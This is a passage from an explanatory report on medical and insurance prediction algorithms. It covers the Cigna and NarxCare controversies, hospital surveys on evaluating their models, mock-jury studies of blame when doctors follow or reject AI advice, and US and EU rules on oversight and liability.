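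Cigna answered part of the suit with a sworn statement from one of its medical executives. The judge accepted that three plaintiffs had no standing to sue over PxDx because the system had not denied their treatment (InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*). In the same March 2025 ruling, he dismissed the claims for denied benefits but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them, and let other parts of the suit proceed (Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead*, 2025). Another plaintiff left the case in August 2026, after which two remained (*Joint Stipulation*, 2026). The parties were still asking for more time later that month.

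The dispute over standing shows one difficulty in challenging a bulk process. Evidence about 300,000 claims may suggest that the process was improper, but a patient who sues has to show that Cigna used it on her own claim. Cigna has the records that would show this, while the patient may have only a denial letter.

### NarxCare's opioid scores

US states keep databases of prescriptions for opioids and other controlled drugs. NarxCare, a product of Bamboo Health, turns these records into scores for doctors and pharmacists to see when they prescribe or dispense. One of them, the Overdose Risk Score, runs from 0 to 999. In 2023, *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms* reported that NarxCare was in use in all 50 states and in 44 of the country's 54 prescription-monitoring programmes.

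The same article found only three public studies of how well the Overdose Risk Score predicted opioid-related harm. They covered small groups of patients in Ohio, Indiana and Michigan, and found the score somewhat predictive and about as good as simpler warning signs. Nobody had published a comparison of its accuracy across patient groups, or tested whether showing clinicians the score prevented overdoses or led them to withhold needed treatment. STORM, by contrast, had randomised evaluations.

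Bamboo Health disputes that NarxCare lacks validation, and announced in a press release that a peer-reviewed study had found it effective as an initial screening tool (Bamboo Health, 2021). But the study compared one of NarxCare's scores with a World Health Organization questionnaire about drug use, not with later overdoses. Of the people the score rated as moderate or high risk, the questionnaire rated about 35% as low risk. These people were more likely to report a disability and severe pain, so the score may cast suspicion on patients who have good reason to take opioids. The score also missed about 29% of the people the questionnaire rated as moderate or high risk.

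*Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring* describes an attempt to reconstruct the Overdose Risk Score from its documentation, using insurance claims and California's prescription database. The researchers trained several kinds of statistical model to predict addiction treatment or broader opioid-related harm instead of overdose deaths. How well such approximations perform is weak evidence about the real score's accuracy. Testing that accuracy would require the scores that NarxCare gave to patients.

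The score's purpose is also unclear. Bamboo Health says on its website that the score does not predict whether someone will die of an overdose and should only prompt a closer look at the patient's prescriptions. Nevada PMP's user guide, *Explain the Overdose Risk Score*, says that nobody should deny a patient medication solely because of information in a NarxCare report. Yet other user guides recommend particular actions for particular ranges of the score. If a pharmacist turns a patient away because of a high score, the company can say that the pharmacist misused it.

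A pharmacist may see that a patient's many prescriptions came from several doctors at one cancer clinic, and ignore the risk score. But she cannot tell from one patient whether people who score 650 are in more danger than people who score 300, and she may not learn what happened to a patient she turned away.

Researchers could find out by linking the scores to later overdoses. Others did this for Epic's opioid model, comparing its predictions with outcomes for 704,764 primary care patients. More than 2,000 had an overdose or a diagnosis of opioid use disorder, and the model had flagged only 185 of them, according to Filter's *Primary Care “Opioid Risk Scores” Poorly Predict Individual OD Risk*.

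Researchers and addiction specialists objected to NarxCare, and patients told reporters that it had harmed them. The Center for U.S. Policy, an advocacy group, petitioned the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, to declare NarxCare misbranded (Becker's Hospital Review's *Center for U.S. Policy wants NarxCare off the market*). These complaints do not show how many patients lost treatment because of a score, or how many overdoses the scores helped to prevent.

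### Failures that nobody noticed

People discovered these problems because they had the necessary information. Walter knew that her insurer had stopped paying. Obermeyer's team had scores, health records and race for the same patients. If the cost model had been equally unfair to people without a car, the same method would probably have missed it, because medical records seldom include car ownership.

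Complaints also mostly reveal one kind of error. Patients may appeal if nH Predict predicts too short a nursing-home stay, but they have no reason to if the prediction is too long. Even if the tool were wrong equally often in both directions, nearly all the reported cases would involve predictions that were too short. With NarxCare, a patient who cannot get painkillers may contact a reporter, but the family of someone who had a low score and died of an overdose may never learn that there was a score.

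Case reports also cannot show whether patients would have been better off without the model. That requires a comparison group, which none of these cases had. Insurers denied claims long before they had algorithms, and doctors choosing patients for extra help without a model might also have favoured those they saw most often.

The number of known cases is a poor guide to the number of failures. The QRISK2 fault lasted seven years at thousands of practices, although anyone could have exposed it by comparing SystmOne's scores with those of the free online version. A similar fault could easily last longer in a model that only one hospital uses and that has no second version to compare it with.

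## Surveys of hospitals and mock-jury experiments on blame

A fault like the one in SystmOne can go unnoticed for years unless somebody compares the model's scores with other evidence. In a federal data brief, Chang and colleagues found that 71% of US hospitals used predictive models in 2024. They also report how many hospitals make such comparisons and whom the hospitals hold accountable for making them.

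### How many hospitals check their models

The survey asked hospitals with predictive models what share of those models they had evaluated using data from their own hospital or health system.

| What the hospital evaluated | At least a few models | All or most models | Respondent didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Performance after deployment | 79% | 58% | 18% |

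About 3% of hospitals reported making no checks for accuracy, and about 5% reported making none for bias. At most of the hospitals that did not report a check, the respondent didn't know whether one had been made. The survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's health IT, typically the chief information officer. If that person cannot say whether anyone has tested the models for bias, a nurse or doctor who suspects a problem may have trouble finding out whom to tell.

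The true shares are probably lower than the table suggests. Only 51% of hospitals responded. The researchers weighted the answers to reflect hospitals' size, ownership and other characteristics, but weighting would not correct the results if hospitals with good oversight were more likely to respond. Hospitals also reported on their own practices, and a study of the previous year's survey warned that concern about biased algorithms could have led some to overstate their checks, according to MedTech Dive.

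Hospitals may also mean different things by "evaluation". TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers* describes interviews with 27 US health care leaders in May and June 2026. Some used "validating" an AI tool to mean checking that a workflow was effective, while others meant tracking accuracy, bias and safety over time. This ambiguity matters more for the survey's question about "evaluation or monitoring" after deployment, which gave no examples, than for its question about accuracy, which gave sensitivity and specificity as examples.

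A hospital could also answer yes based on data from elsewhere in its health system. That may not be enough, because the Epic Sepsis Model's accuracy varied considerably among nine hospitals. Independent hospitals have no such data, and only 41% of those with predictive models had evaluated all or most of them for accuracy, compared with 76% of hospitals in larger systems. Independent hospitals were also much less likely to use predictive models at all (37%, compared with 86%).

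Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) report in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 81% of US hospitals used some form of AI by 2025 and 77% used generative AI, mostly to draft notes from recorded consultations. They found that 57% had a predictive model built into the health record. Their study counted respondents who didn't know as non-users, while the older one left them out, so this figure need not mean that hospitals had abandoned such models since 2024. The American Hospital Association (2026) still asks hospitals what share of their predictive models they have evaluated with local data, and also asks what share of their AI tools they have development and testing information for.

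### Accountability for the model

The 2024 survey asked who was "accountable for evaluating models" and let respondents choose several answers. A committee for predictive models was the most common choice (66%), followed by division or department leaders (60%), a committee for clinical decision support in general (56%), a senior executive (55%) and IT staff (41%). Most hospitals (74%) chose more than one answer, and 38% chose four or five.

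Chang and colleagues compare this arrangement to banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors each check the bank's models. The comparison gives hospitals more credit than the survey supports, because those three groups have distinct jobs and the survey did not ask hospitals how they divide the work. With five accountable parties, each may assume that another is doing the checking.

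The question was also about the model as a whole, and no survey question covered who reviews each patient's score. A hospital could truthfully report that it had evaluated its sepsis model for accuracy and bias, and that five parties were accountable for that evaluation, even if nobody watched the screen where the model's alerts appear.

Duke's health system is an example of well-organised responsibility for models. In 2022 it oversaw 52 algorithms through its Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support Oversight programme, according to Duke AI Health's *Duke Authors Introduce Framework for Clinical Algorithm Oversight*. Teams present their models to a committee supported by three specialised subcommittees. The vice dean for data science and the chief health information officer co-chair the committee. It reviews each model from development through validation and introduction, and for as long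 as clinicians use it. Reviewers consider whether the model is accurate, safe, usable and free of bias, and whether it remains stable.

The committee oversees models, not individual patients' scores. In Duke's sepsis programme, rapid response nurses look only at the patients the model flags. For patients it doesn't flag, the committee's audit may be the only check on the model.

Duke is probably not typical. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* cites interviews at academic medical centres in which researchers found three kinds of oversight, which they called well-defined, emerging and interpersonal. Resources and infrastructure helped determine which kind a centre had.

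Clinicians may not know what their organisation has decided about responsibility. In March 2026 the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 203 physicians and 152 nurses for Wolters Kluwer Health, a company that sells clinical information products. According to TechTarget's *Survey*, 27% said their organisation had a published policy on generative AI. Of those, 22% knew of rules dividing responsibilities between clinicians and AI tools, which is about 21 of the 355 people surveyed. The poll did not cover risk scores, which hospitals have used for longer and may have clearer rules about.

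### Blame for following or rejecting advice

Without clear rules, a clinician has to guess who will take the blame if a patient is harmed. Legal scholars had predicted that doctors would be wary of unusual AI advice, because malpractice law tends to favour standard care. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested this prediction by asking about 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor as jurors would.

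Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI system to recommend chemotherapy doses. The system recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large. The doctor either accepted the advice or rejected it and gave the other dose. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, and higher ratings implied less blame.

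Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts appoint medical experts, whose opinion often decides a malpractice case. The average ratings are easiest to compare when grouped by the dose the patient received:

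| Dose the doctor gave | AI's advice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Nonstandard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In the 2020 experiment, in which the treatment had harmed the patient, a doctor who followed the AI's recommendation scored 1.22 points higher than one who gave the same dose against its advice, whether or not that dose was standard. Giving the standard dose raised the score by only 0.68 points. Support from the AI therefore protected the doctor more than following standard care did.

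The legal scholars' prediction was wrong for these participants. They did not judge a doctor more favourably for rejecting nonstandard advice and giving the standard dose, and in 2020 they judged that doctor slightly less favourably. Doctors had a clearly safer choice only when the AI system recommended the standard dose, and that choice was to accept the recommendation.

Tacconelli and colleagues say that they replicated the earlier result. They found the same pattern among US adults, but the advantage of the AI's support was only 0.42 points, about a third of the earlier figure. Opinions of AI may have changed in the three years between the studies, or the two samples may have differed in other ways. The advantage was even smaller among German adults, and almost absent when the doctor gave the nonstandard dose.

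The German physicians gave higher ratings overall and seemed to put more weight on the AI's advice when the dose was nonstandard. They rated a doctor who followed the AI's advice to give a nonstandard dose as highly as one who followed its advice to give the standard dose. All of them worked at academic hospitals, and they may have had less experience with malpractice cases than the experts German courts appoint.

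### A radiologist who missed what the AI found

Chemotherapy doses involve a choice between treatments. A radiologist who overlooks a tumour has made a plainer mistake, and an AI system that found the tumour makes the mistake look worse. In a study that Grayson Baird of Brown University and colleagues published in NEJM AI in 2025, 652 participants read about a radiologist sued for missing a brain bleed and 682 about one sued for missing lung cancer. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient:

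| What participants read about the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but 50% of its positive results are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The share of participants who sided with the patient was 13 to 17 percentage points higher when the AI had found the abnormality that the radiologist missed than when there was no AI. If the AI had missed it too, its error did not clearly help the radiologist's defence unless participants also learned how seldom the AI's negative results were wrong.

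Michael Bernstein, the lead author, suggests that people tend to think AI gets everything right, and sympathise more with a radiologist who contradicts it once they know it makes mistakes (Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025)). Learning that half the AI's alarms were false removed the whole penalty for contradicting it in the brain-bleed case, but less than half of the penalty in the lung-cancer case.

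Many deployed systems raise more false alarms than that. At Michigan, 88% of the hospital stays flagged by the first Epic Sepsis Model at the hospital's threshold were false alarms. A doctor sued for dismissing one of the correct alerts could use that figure in her defence, but only if the hospital had measured it. Evaluating a model on local patients therefore has a legal use as well as a clinical one. But it could hurt the hospital's own defence if it showed that the model was poor and the hospital kept using it.

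Whether a radiologist reads a scan before seeing the AI's result also affects blame. In a 2026 study in Nature Health, Bernstein and colleagues presented 282 mock jurors with a hypothetical malpractice case in which a radiologist had missed an abnormality that the AI flagged. Nearly 75% of the jurors found a breach of duty when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after.

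If the two groups were about equal in size, chance is unlikely to explain a gap of roughly 22 points, though the true gap could be from about 11 to 33 points. The jurors may have seen the second reading as a sign of care. One could also argue that a radiologist who looks twice, the second time with the AI's flag in view, has less excuse for missing the abnormality.

Having doctors judge a case before they see the AI's answer may reduce the blame they face more than it reduces their mistakes. In the dermatology experiment by Xu and colleagues, doing so made no clear difference to final accuracy. According to AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether two readings would reduce a radiologist's liability when the AI also misses the abnormality.

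### The incentive to accept a flag

These results make it more plausible that doctors who fear blame will accept AI flags they doubt. A patient is unlikely to sue over an unnecessary scan, but if a doctor dismisses a flag and the finding turns out to be cancer, a jury may learn that the AI was right.

This pressure existed before AI. With no AI in the case, 65% of the mock jurors sided with the patient whose lung cancer the radiologist had missed. That rose to 79% when an AI had correctly flagged the cancer, so most of the legal risk comes from missing the cancer itself. But the flag also leaves evidence, because some institutions keep AI findings permanently with the patient's images, as *Radiologist burnout* notes. The paper also cites a survey of breast-imaging specialists in which more than 52% named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress.

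The radiology experiments suggest that doctors have a reason to accept an AI's alarms, but much less reason to accept its reassurance. A radiologist who sees a tumour on a scan that the AI has cleared has little reason to keep quiet, because the AI's agreement would barely protect her if the patient sued. Fear of blame should therefore lead to extra tests and treatment more than to missed diagnoses. The chemotherapy experiments suggest a broader incentive to agree with the AI, because its support helped the doctor whichever dose she gave.

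### Blame for the hospital

A hospital chooses the software and decides how involved its doctors are in using the output. *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*, a 2026 paper that the University of Cambridge summarises, describes two experiments, with 299 and 602 participants, on how this involvement affects blame when AI contributes to a patient's injury. Participants held the hospital less responsible only when a physician was substantially involved.

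Participants seem to have judged human review by how much there was. This is sensible, because a doctor who signs one denial a second, as the plaintiffs allege happened at Cigna, adds little to an automated decision. But the public usually has to rely on the organisation's own description of what its doctors did. A hospital that wants to avoid blame could give doctors more time with each case or describe a brief check as thorough.

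Involving a physician may also shift blame rather than reduce it. Mock jurors in the radiology experiments readily found against a doctor who had failed to act on a correct flag. A hospital that appoints a named reviewer may therefore reduce its own share of the blame and increase the reviewer's, even if it gives the reviewer too little time to do the job well.

### Hypothetical cases and real lawsuits

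In every version of the chemotherapy case the treatment harmed the patient, and Tacconelli and colleagues told participants to accept that the doctor's decision had caused the harm. The ratings therefore measure blame after harm has occurred. Tobia and colleagues point out that a doctor's legal risk also depends on how often her decisions harm people.

In a hypothetical example, an AI system gives bad advice about 100 patients, and every harmed patient sues. If doctors accept the advice, 20 patients are harmed, and jurors find against the doctor in half of the cases, or 10. If doctors reject it, only 4 patients are harmed, so even if jurors find against the doctor in three-quarters of the cases, doctors lose only 3. Rejecting the advice is much safer for both doctors and patients in this example, although jurors judge each rejection more harshly. A doctor with good reason to think the AI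 is wrong should not take these experiments as legal advice to follow it.

Participants in the chemotherapy experiments also had much less information than a real jury would. They read a short description and answered an online survey, without hearing expert witnesses argue over whether the doctor should have trusted the AI. Expert testimony might weaken the effect of the AI's advice, for example by revealing how often the AI is wrong. Most malpractice claims settle before a jury hears them, though lawyers negotiate with a likely verdict in mind.

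In all the chemotherapy and radiology cases, a doctor had the patient's information and made a decision about it. A veteran whose suicide-risk score falls just below the cutoff may have no such doctor. A jury would have to consider the people who chose the cutoff, the committee that approved the model, and the company or agency that built it. These experiments do not test how jurors would divide the blame among them.

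## What laws and professional rules require

In a lawsuit, blame would depend partly on what the law required of the doctor, the hospital and the developer. A law can require a person to review each output before anyone acts on it, or it can make someone responsible for the system as a whole. Most rules on medical software take the second approach. The rules that require review of each output mostly apply to denials of care or payment, so they do little for a patient whom a model scores as low-risk and nobody examines.

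### The FDA's exemption for software a clinician can check

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including much medical software. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted decision support software that meets four conditions. The software must:

- not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a continuous heart tracing;
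- display or analyse medical information, such as a patient's diagnoses or a treatment guideline;
- support a health professional's decisions or give her recommendations;
- let her independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software when deciding about an individual patient.

The independent-review condition concerns what the developer intends clinicians to be able to do, and nobody has to show that clinicians actually do it. The alerts in Lyell's prescribing experiment might well have met this condition, because students could open a drug reference from each one, yet the students still followed many false alerts. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA's guidance on how it interprets the four conditions, includes drug-interaction warnings among its examples of exempt software.

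The FDA has considered automation bias when interpreting the exemption since at least 2022. In that year's guidance, it looked at how automated the software was and how urgent the decision. A high level of either suggested that the software was replacing the clinician's judgement instead of supporting it, as Crowell & Moring's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* explains, and the FDA regarded such software as a device.

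The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and issued a minor correction on 29 January. The guidance now treats automation bias as a reason why a clinician may be unable to review a recommendation independently. The FDA reasons that people rely on software more in an emergency because they have no time to consider anything else. The new guidance is more permissive in some ways. According to Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026?* (2026), developers can describe their methods in less detail, and the FDA will not enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

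Under the new guidance, software that analyses a patient's record and raises a sepsis alarm is a device. A score for the risk of a future heart attack or stroke can avoid enforcement, but not if it predicts that risk for the next 24 hours. A score for suicide risk over the next 30 days falls between these two examples.

Automation bias depends on more than urgency. In Rosbach's experiment, pathologists followed wrong estimates equally often with and without a countdown, although their errors were larger with one. A reviewer with two weeks to examine a flagged patient may also have hundreds of other charts to read. The FDA's guidance concerns the time available for a decision, and a developer cannot know how many decisions a hospital will assign to each reviewer.

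If software is a medical device, its manufacturer must meet quality standards and report deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused. Hospitals must also report such deaths. These duties make someone accountable for the system, but they don't require a clinician to review every score. Reporting also depends on somebody connecting a death with the software, which is difficult when the software failed to show an alert.

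Some population-scale models may also fall outside device regulation because the Cures Act exempts software for a health care facility's administrative support. The exemption's examples include "population health management" and predicting future use of care from past insurance claims. The cost model that Obermeyer's team studied resembles both. The exemption makes sense for software that forecasts next year's budget, but a health system can use similar software to decide which patients get extra help.

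Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, has argued that models academic medical centres build for their own use need a separate regulatory framework, because the rules for commercial devices do not suit them and leaving them unregulated would be unsafe. Three experts who spoke to RAPS for *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* supported his plan, which would need an act of Congress.

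### Discrimination by decision tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, which include most hospitals and many insurers. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule applying the ban to "patient care decision support tools". The term covers risk scores, insurers' software and paper flowcharts, according to Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*.

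The rule also requires organisations to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. HHS spelled out these duties after organisations said it would be hard to tell whether a tool was discriminatory. Organisations had to comply from May 2025. An organisation with at least 15 employees must also name a coordinator for its Section 1557 duties, but that person does not have to check individual scores.

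A hospital using the cost model could have followed the rule and still missed a serious problem. The model used age and sex but not race. The hospital would have had to examine it because of those two inputs, but checking how they affected the score could easily have missed a racial disparity that came from predicting cost. The general ban on discrimination would still apply, but someone would first have to find the disparity.

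Enforcement is uncertain. Before the compliance date, the American College of Radiology (ACR) reported that the government's priorities had changed and that several online compliance resources had disappeared. The Section 1557 regulations were still in force in July 2026, according to eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024). But HHS has since changed how it enforces Title VI, the civil rights law from which Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination. *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026), from the health policy organisation KFF, describes a new rule that ends the use of disparate impact (unequal effects without proof of intent) to establish discrimination.

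That change matters for predictive models because a model can produce a disparity that nobody intended. It is unclear how far the change limits the separate rule on decision tools. If HHS requires proof of intent there too, a hospital whose model disadvantages Black patients might face little risk of enforcement unless it knew about the disparity and did nothing.

### The end of federal model labels

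The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, certifies electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software to avoid cuts in their Medicare payments. In 2024, 99% of hospitals reported having it.

An ONC rule that took effect in January 2025 required developers of certified software to make available 31 pieces of information about each predictive model they supplied, including its intended use, its training data and the results of any tests for accuracy and fairness. Developers also had to assess and manage each model's risks and review their documentation annually. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the 31 pieces of information to a nutrition label in a letter about ONC's plan to stop requiring them.

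In December 2025, ONC proposed removing these requirements. Its final rule, published on 28 October 2026, ends them on 28 December 2026. ONC had proposed removing 34 of the 60 existing certification requirements but removed 14. In *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC presents the rule as a way to reduce developers' workload and support innovation.

*ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (National Law Review, 2026) describes one of ONC's reasons: according to developers, most clinicians did not engage with the labels. This is plausible, since a nurse answering a sepsis alert has little use for a description of the training data. But a committee deciding whether to buy the model, or an analyst investigating why it misses certain patients, could use it, so low use by clinicians is weak evidence that a hospital did not need the information.

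Hospitals can still use their contracts to require developers to provide the information. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) advises them to review their agreements, because commenters warned that developers might start selling removed functions as optional extras. Large health systems have more negotiating power than independent hospitals. Independent hospitals were already less likely to evaluate their models on local data, and the rule may widen that gap.

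ONC still requires certified software to let users give feedback on alerts that follow rules written in advance. Such feedback could help to expose faults, as similar complaints exposed the cyclosporine fault, but the requirement doesn't cover predictive models.

### Insurance denials

Insurers face the strictest requirements for individual review. Since January 2024, Medicare Advantage plans have had to base decisions about medical necessity on the patient's circumstances, including medical history, doctors' recommendations and clinical notes. Before a plan refuses care as medically unnecessary, a physician or other health professional with relevant expertise must review the decision.

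The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, explained in February 2024 how this applies to algorithms. A plan may use software to predict how long a patient will need nursing-home care, but it cannot stop paying based on that prediction alone. Before ending payment, it must reassess the patient's condition and find that she no longer qualifies. This explanation closely fits the dispute over nH Predict, although CMS issued it years after Frances Walter lost her coverage.

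The rules govern the decision to stop paying, but they do not prevent an insurer from using software such as nH Predict to choose the day of a review, so a prediction can still influence care. Each plan must have a committee that annually reviews its policies on approving care. The committee could look for this influence, but the rules do not specifically require it to compare predictions with outcomes.

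California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits insurers from letting AI or other software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional can do so, after considering the patient's own circumstances. The insurer must also review the software's performance periodically and allow regulators to inspect the software. In Texas, SB 815 bars insurers' reviewers from using automated systems to make an adverse decision, even in part.

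None of these laws sets a minimum time for a review. If a doctor signs denials in bulk, as Cigna's doctors allegedly did, a regulator could argue that the doctor did not consider each patient's circumstances. But the regulator would need records of how long each review took, which the denial letter does not show. The laws also let insurers approve care automatically, which is sensible because a mistaken approval seldom harms the patient.

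### Diagnosis with AI in Texas

Since September 2025, Texas's SB 1188 has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis or treatment recommendations to tell their patients. They must also review all records created with AI, following standards set by the Texas Medical Board.

This rule is workable for a doctor who asks a chatbot about one patient, but it would be impossible to apply to every risk score. The Epic Sepsis Model produces a score every 15 minutes, or 96 a day for each patient. In a hospital with 500 inpatients, that is 48,000 a day. Even at ten seconds each, reviewing them would take 133 hours of work a day.

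The law probably does not require anyone to review a score that stayed below the alert threshold, because it covers practitioners who use AI, and no practitioner may have used that score. If so, a doctor must review an AI-written note about a patient she has already examined, but nobody has to review a score that determines whether a patient is examined at all.

### Malpractice and product liability in the United States

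Without a specific statute, an injured patient must rely mainly on state negligence law. She must show that someone breached a duty of care owed to her and that the breach caused her injury. Courts compare a doctor's conduct with that of a reasonably careful doctor in the same situation. A doctor who follows wrong advice from software is therefore not automatically liable, but cannot escape liability just by pointing to the software. The mock-jury results suggest that the software's advice may affect how jurors apply this standard.

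Professional bodies also place responsibility on the physician. In 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards advised its members that physicians who choose to use AI accept responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations. That principle depends on the physician having made a choice, but when a hospital runs a model on every patient on a ward, the physician may not have chosen the model and may not see its output.

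A hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence. In many states it can also be liable for its own negligence, for example if it buys unsuitable equipment or fails to maintain it. That liability could extend to a hospital that installs a model without testing it, ignores evidence that the model misses patients, or sends alerts to a screen that nobody watches. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published guidance on AI that recommends local testing and continued monitoring. The guidance is voluntary, but a patient's lawyer could cite it as evidence of what a careful hospital does.

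Suing the developer is often harder. Courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. If it is, the developer can be liable for a defect without proof of carelessness. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a manufacturer can usually meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor. The Supreme Court ruled in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that federal law bars many state claims over devices approved through the FDA's most demanding process. Most AI devices go through a less demanding one, so that ruling often won't apply.

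The learned intermediary doctrine is based on the idea that a doctor stands between the product and the patient. If a model gives a patient a low score and no doctor sees it, there is no intermediary to receive a warning or weigh it against what they know about the patient, so a court could reasonably decide that the doctrine does not apply. The developer might reply that it warned the hospital, which decided how to use the scores.

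A patient who develops sepsis without triggering an alert could argue that the hospital should have chosen a lower threshold. The hospital could answer that the extra false alarms would have worn out its nurses, and a court might find that trade-off reasonable.

She would also have trouble proving causation, because without the model there would have been no alert about her either. She might have to show that the model made her care worse, perhaps because a nurse took the lack of an alert as reassurance, or that a careful hospital would have had a system that caught her case. Either is possible to prove, but harder than showing that a doctor dismissed a correct alert.

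Veterans can sue the US government for a Veterans Health Administration doctor's negligence, but the Federal Tort Claims Act bars claims over decisions that involve policy judgement. The choice to flag the top 0.1% of patients for REACH VET is plausibly such a decision. A veteran's family might therefore have a claim if a clinician mishandled a flag, but not if the cutoff kept the veteran off the list.

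In October 2026, groups representing hospitals and doctors responded to an FDA proposal on devices that use generative AI by urging the agency to make technology companies responsible for the devices' safety and performance. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that the groups argued the makers are best placed to evaluate the tools. This argument is good for flaws in the model itself, but weaker for problems that arise from a hospital's choices, such as its alert threshold or the number of reviewers it employs.

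### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is unusual among statutes in naming automation bias. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output, stop it, and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

Awareness alone may not help much, since warnings did not stop students in Skitka's and Lyell's studies from following faulty automation. Being able to disregard a recommendation helps only if the person can tell which recommendations are wrong.

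Article 26 requires a hospital that deploys a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The hospital must also monitor the system, report serious incidents and keep the system's logs for at least six months. None of these duties requires a person to review each output. In Article 14, lawmakers chose to require such review for systems that identify people from biometric data, such as a face, but not for medical systems. Two people must generally confirm a biometric match separately before anyone acts on it.

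The logs could especially help patients whom a model missed, because an analyst can compare low scores with later outcomes. But the six-month minimum is too short for some models. STORM predicts events over one year and QRISK2 over ten, so a hospital that kept logs only for the minimum period would delete the scores before it could test them.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start for many systems in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The European Parliament approved the delay by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the changes were in force by late July (Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026)). Two dates now matter for health care:

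- **2 December 2027** for systems that are high-risk because of their use. These include software that sorts emergency patients by urgency, assesses risk for health insurance or helps decide who qualifies for public health services.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that already need outside certification under EU safety law. These include most medical software that informs diagnosis or treatment.

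The requirements generally do not apply to systems already on the market unless someone changes their design significantly. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* notes that the cutoff for existing systems has moved along with the new deadlines. A hospital could therefore keep using an old risk score for years without these protections. The European Commission also proposed in December 2025 that most high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to medical devices, so the rules for these devices may change again before 2028.

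### A score as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives patients the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that the patient explicitly consents to, that are necessary for a contract, or that the law authorises. In the first two cases, the patient can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision. The limits are tighter for automated decisions that use health data, which usually require explicit consent or a substantial public interest set out in law.

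An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by arguing that its software only produces a score and someone else makes the decision. The EU's Court of Justice considered this argument in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company. A bank had refused a loan to a person known as OQ because of a SCHUFA score. When OQ asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the company gave a general description but kept the details secret, and argued that the banks made the decisions.

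The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The court reasoned that people would otherwise lose their protection when one organisation calculated the score and another acted on it. The bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA could claim that it had not made any decision.

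The same reasoning could apply to a company that scores patients for hospitals or insurers. If an insurer nearly always refuses care when the score is low, adding an employee who confirms each refusal would not necessarily take the score outside Article 22. If clinicians regularly examine patients and depart from the score, the company can argue more convincingly that the score is only one piece of evidence.

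A bank employee sees the applications that the bank refuses, but hospital reviewers usually see only the patients whom the model flags. Flagged patients therefore get human involvement, while the decision not to examine the others may be entirely automated. Whether that omission affects a patient significantly enough for Article 22 is open to argument. The claim is weak if the patient missed an extra phone call and stronger if the patient missed effective treatment. The SCHUFA judgment concerned a refused loan and does not settle the question. To bring either claim, the patient would first have to learn that the score existed.

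### The new EU product liability rules

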